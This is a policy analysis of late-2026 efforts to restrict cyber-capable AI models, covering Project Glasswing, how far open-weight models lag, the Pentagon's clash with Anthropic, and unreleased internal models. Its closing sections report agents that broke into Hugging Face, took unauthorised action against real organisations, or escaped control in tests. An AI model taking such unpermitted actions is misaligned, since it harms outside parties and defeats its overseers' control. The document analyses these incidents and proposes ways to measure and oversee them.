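In the best-known restricted release, Project Glasswing, Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview with selected defenders in April so they could find flaws before attackers had a similar model. It later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

Glasswing's defenders had only a short head start, because Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public about two months after announcing the project. The public model had safeguards that the defenders would have found inconvenient. By November, maintainers had fixed only a small fraction of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, so finding flaws early had not yet made most of the affected software safer.

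Expanding the project also weakened the restriction. If each of the 150 new organisations gave 20 employees access, 3,000 more people could use the model, and any of them might misuse it or lose control of an account. The expansion may still be worth the risk if those organisations maintain software that millions of people rely on.

### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber ability. This estimate is based mainly on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. It performed about as well as the best closed models from February on short tasks, and matched one from November 2025 on simulated networks. CAISI (2026) reached a similar result for general ability, comparing GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

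Kimi K3, released in July, is stronger than GLM-5.2 but still well behind the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested whether models could exploit 41 known software flaws. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. This gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but the public versions have them on. Moonshot has since published Kimi K3's parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

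Open-weight models keep improving, so the lag only delays when they reach a given capability. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model will match the best public cyber models of December 2026 between April and July 2027. It could take longer if open-weight developers can't repeat the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. It could also happen sooner, because AISI did not try every way of improving the open-weight models' performance.

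Whether the delay helps depends on what people do with it. A software company that fixes a flaw within four months is safe from anyone who finds that flaw later. A waterworks that leaves its equipment unchanged for ten years gains almost nothing, because the equipment stays just as hard to attack while the models get better. The delay can protect people for longer in a direct contest, such as when a defender's AI looks for intruders, if the defender always has the newer model.

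Developers could try to build protection into the model itself. In October 2026 AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. The method worked, but further training could undo it. Filtering training data would probably be harder to apply to cyberattacks, since much of what an attacker needs to know is also ordinary programming knowledge.

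### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

Governments face fewer limits. American defence and intelligence agencies had a version of Claude without some of the public version's safeguards. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms of use for this version allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests or enforce these prohibitions by technical means.

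In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow any lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that AI was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

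Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed within days. The two sides still kept talking, and on 4 March the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that they were "very close".

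The Pentagon's best argument was about who makes decisions in a war. Michael said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if officials called the company in real time, but a commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier's permission. The Pentagon also said that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but this claim did badly in court. Anthropic could not access a model once it was on the Pentagon's systems, and government lawyers eventually accepted that Claude was no riskier than any comparable AI.

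On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. That worry applies even if Anthropic has no secret access, because training alone could make a model refuse a request. The Pentagon could look for such refusals in its pre-deployment tests, but tests won't find all of them.

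On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had still not decided on the request in mid-November, according to the entry *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* in the legal database Clearinghouse. Meanwhile, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, so the dispute had not cut the government off from Anthropic's strongest models.

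### What other developers agreed to

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement the day after Trump's order. It accepted "all lawful purposes" but said it had three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI argues in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its limits are stronger than Anthropic's were because they don't rely only on a contract. OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safeguards and keeps security-cleared staff involved.

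This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's earlier arrangement, in which only a promise prevented the two prohibited uses. But OpenAI's contract is looser than its red line on weapons. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or policy requires human control, and American policy is vague about how much control it requires. Keeping the model off the drones themselves is a firmer limit, since a drone that loses its link cannot use a model in a distant data centre, but it would not stop the model from drawing up the list of targets.

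Other companies' terms appear broader, though the public knows less about them. Hiru News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*, a Reuters story, says Google's deal allows "any lawful government purpose". The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, says its May agreements with eight suppliers are for "lawful operational use". Anthropic was not among them. Even OpenAI's limits may not last, because Trump ordered in June an end to contracts with companies that impose such restrictions.

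The dispute shows that a single developer can do little to restrain a state that has other suppliers. A refusal still forces officials to defend the use in public, and it may delay that use if the other models are worse. But a government could also train its own model or run an open-weight one, and no developer's terms would apply to either.

### Models that only developers have

Developers are not selling their strongest models. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*) that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

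Outsiders cannot check how large the gap is, because the evidence is what employees told reporters. Those employees have seen the models, though, and a company gains little from staff who say its next product is unsafe. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would keep the models away from criminals and spies, but it would create the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear, and accidents could still happen. Anthropic has said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and events in 2026 support this. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. In another routine cyber test, at AISI, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI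 has since investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an attack that nobody had authorised.

### Which group could contribute to which scenario

| Group | Strongest models it can use | Main limits | Most plausible contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Frontier models with safeguards | Refusals, classifiers, bans | Leaders' communications: stolen mail and impersonation |
| Users of open-weight models | Models some months behind | Their own skill and hardware | Critical infrastructure: local disruption |
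| Governments | Frontier models on negotiated terms | Their own laws and policies, and contracts | Nuclear escalation and autonomous forces |
| Developers | Unreleased models | Company rules and staff | Critical infrastructure: an accidental attack |

The public's best chance of doing serious harm is by deceiving people, since an impostor needs only a convincing voice and a careless recipient. Someone with an open-weight model can also attack a poorly protected utility repeatedly without the model's developer noticing, which helps because most attempts fail. These groups overlap. The Russian spies Anthropic caught were probably working for a state but used Claude as ordinary customers do.

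Governments matter most for the largest disasters because they already have the nuclear weapons, the soldiers and the money to build robot armies. Even if governments accepted safeguards against misuse, these would do little to prevent such disasters, because harm can also come from permitted use. For example, an officer might ask a model whether an enemy is about to attack and believe a mistaken answer. A classifier would have no reason to block that question.

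The more immediate danger from AI developers is an accident. An agent that escapes from a test could damage a hospital or utility's systems without anyone at the company intending it. A company's leaders could also contribute to a coup if armed forces came to depend on its models, but militaries would first have to automate far more than they have.

### How to find out whether the limits work

Researchers could give teams the same harmless tasks that require an attacker's skills, such as taking over a simulated network. Some teams would use a public model with its safeguards, some the same model without them, and some the best open-weight model. If these groups completed 10, 60 and 50 percent of the tasks, respectively, the safeguards would clearly work on that model, but a real attacker could avoid most of their effect by switching to the open-weight one. If the open-weight teams completed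 only 15 percent, the safeguards would greatly limit what attackers could do, at least until open-weight models caught up.

Developers could report how long each banned operator took to return and how long the new account lasted. They would learn more by sharing these records, because an operator who leaves Claude for a rival's model would appear in Anthropic's figures as a successful ban. Investigators should also record which model attackers used, when they can identify it. If attacks with open-weight models became common a few months after closed models gained the same ability, that would confirm that the lag between closed and open-weight models had only postponed the attacks.

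Useful evidence about governments would come from someone with the clearance to compare the contracts with what agencies did. An inspector general or a congressional committee could check whether any agency had used a model for domestic surveillance or to choose targets without human approval, and publish the answer without describing the operations.

Developers could let outside evaluators test their unreleased models and tell them how many employees can use those models without safeguards. They could also publish how often the models act without permission in internal tests. The evaluators would need their own secure facilities, as AISI's incident showed, and enough independence to report results the company would rather not disclose.
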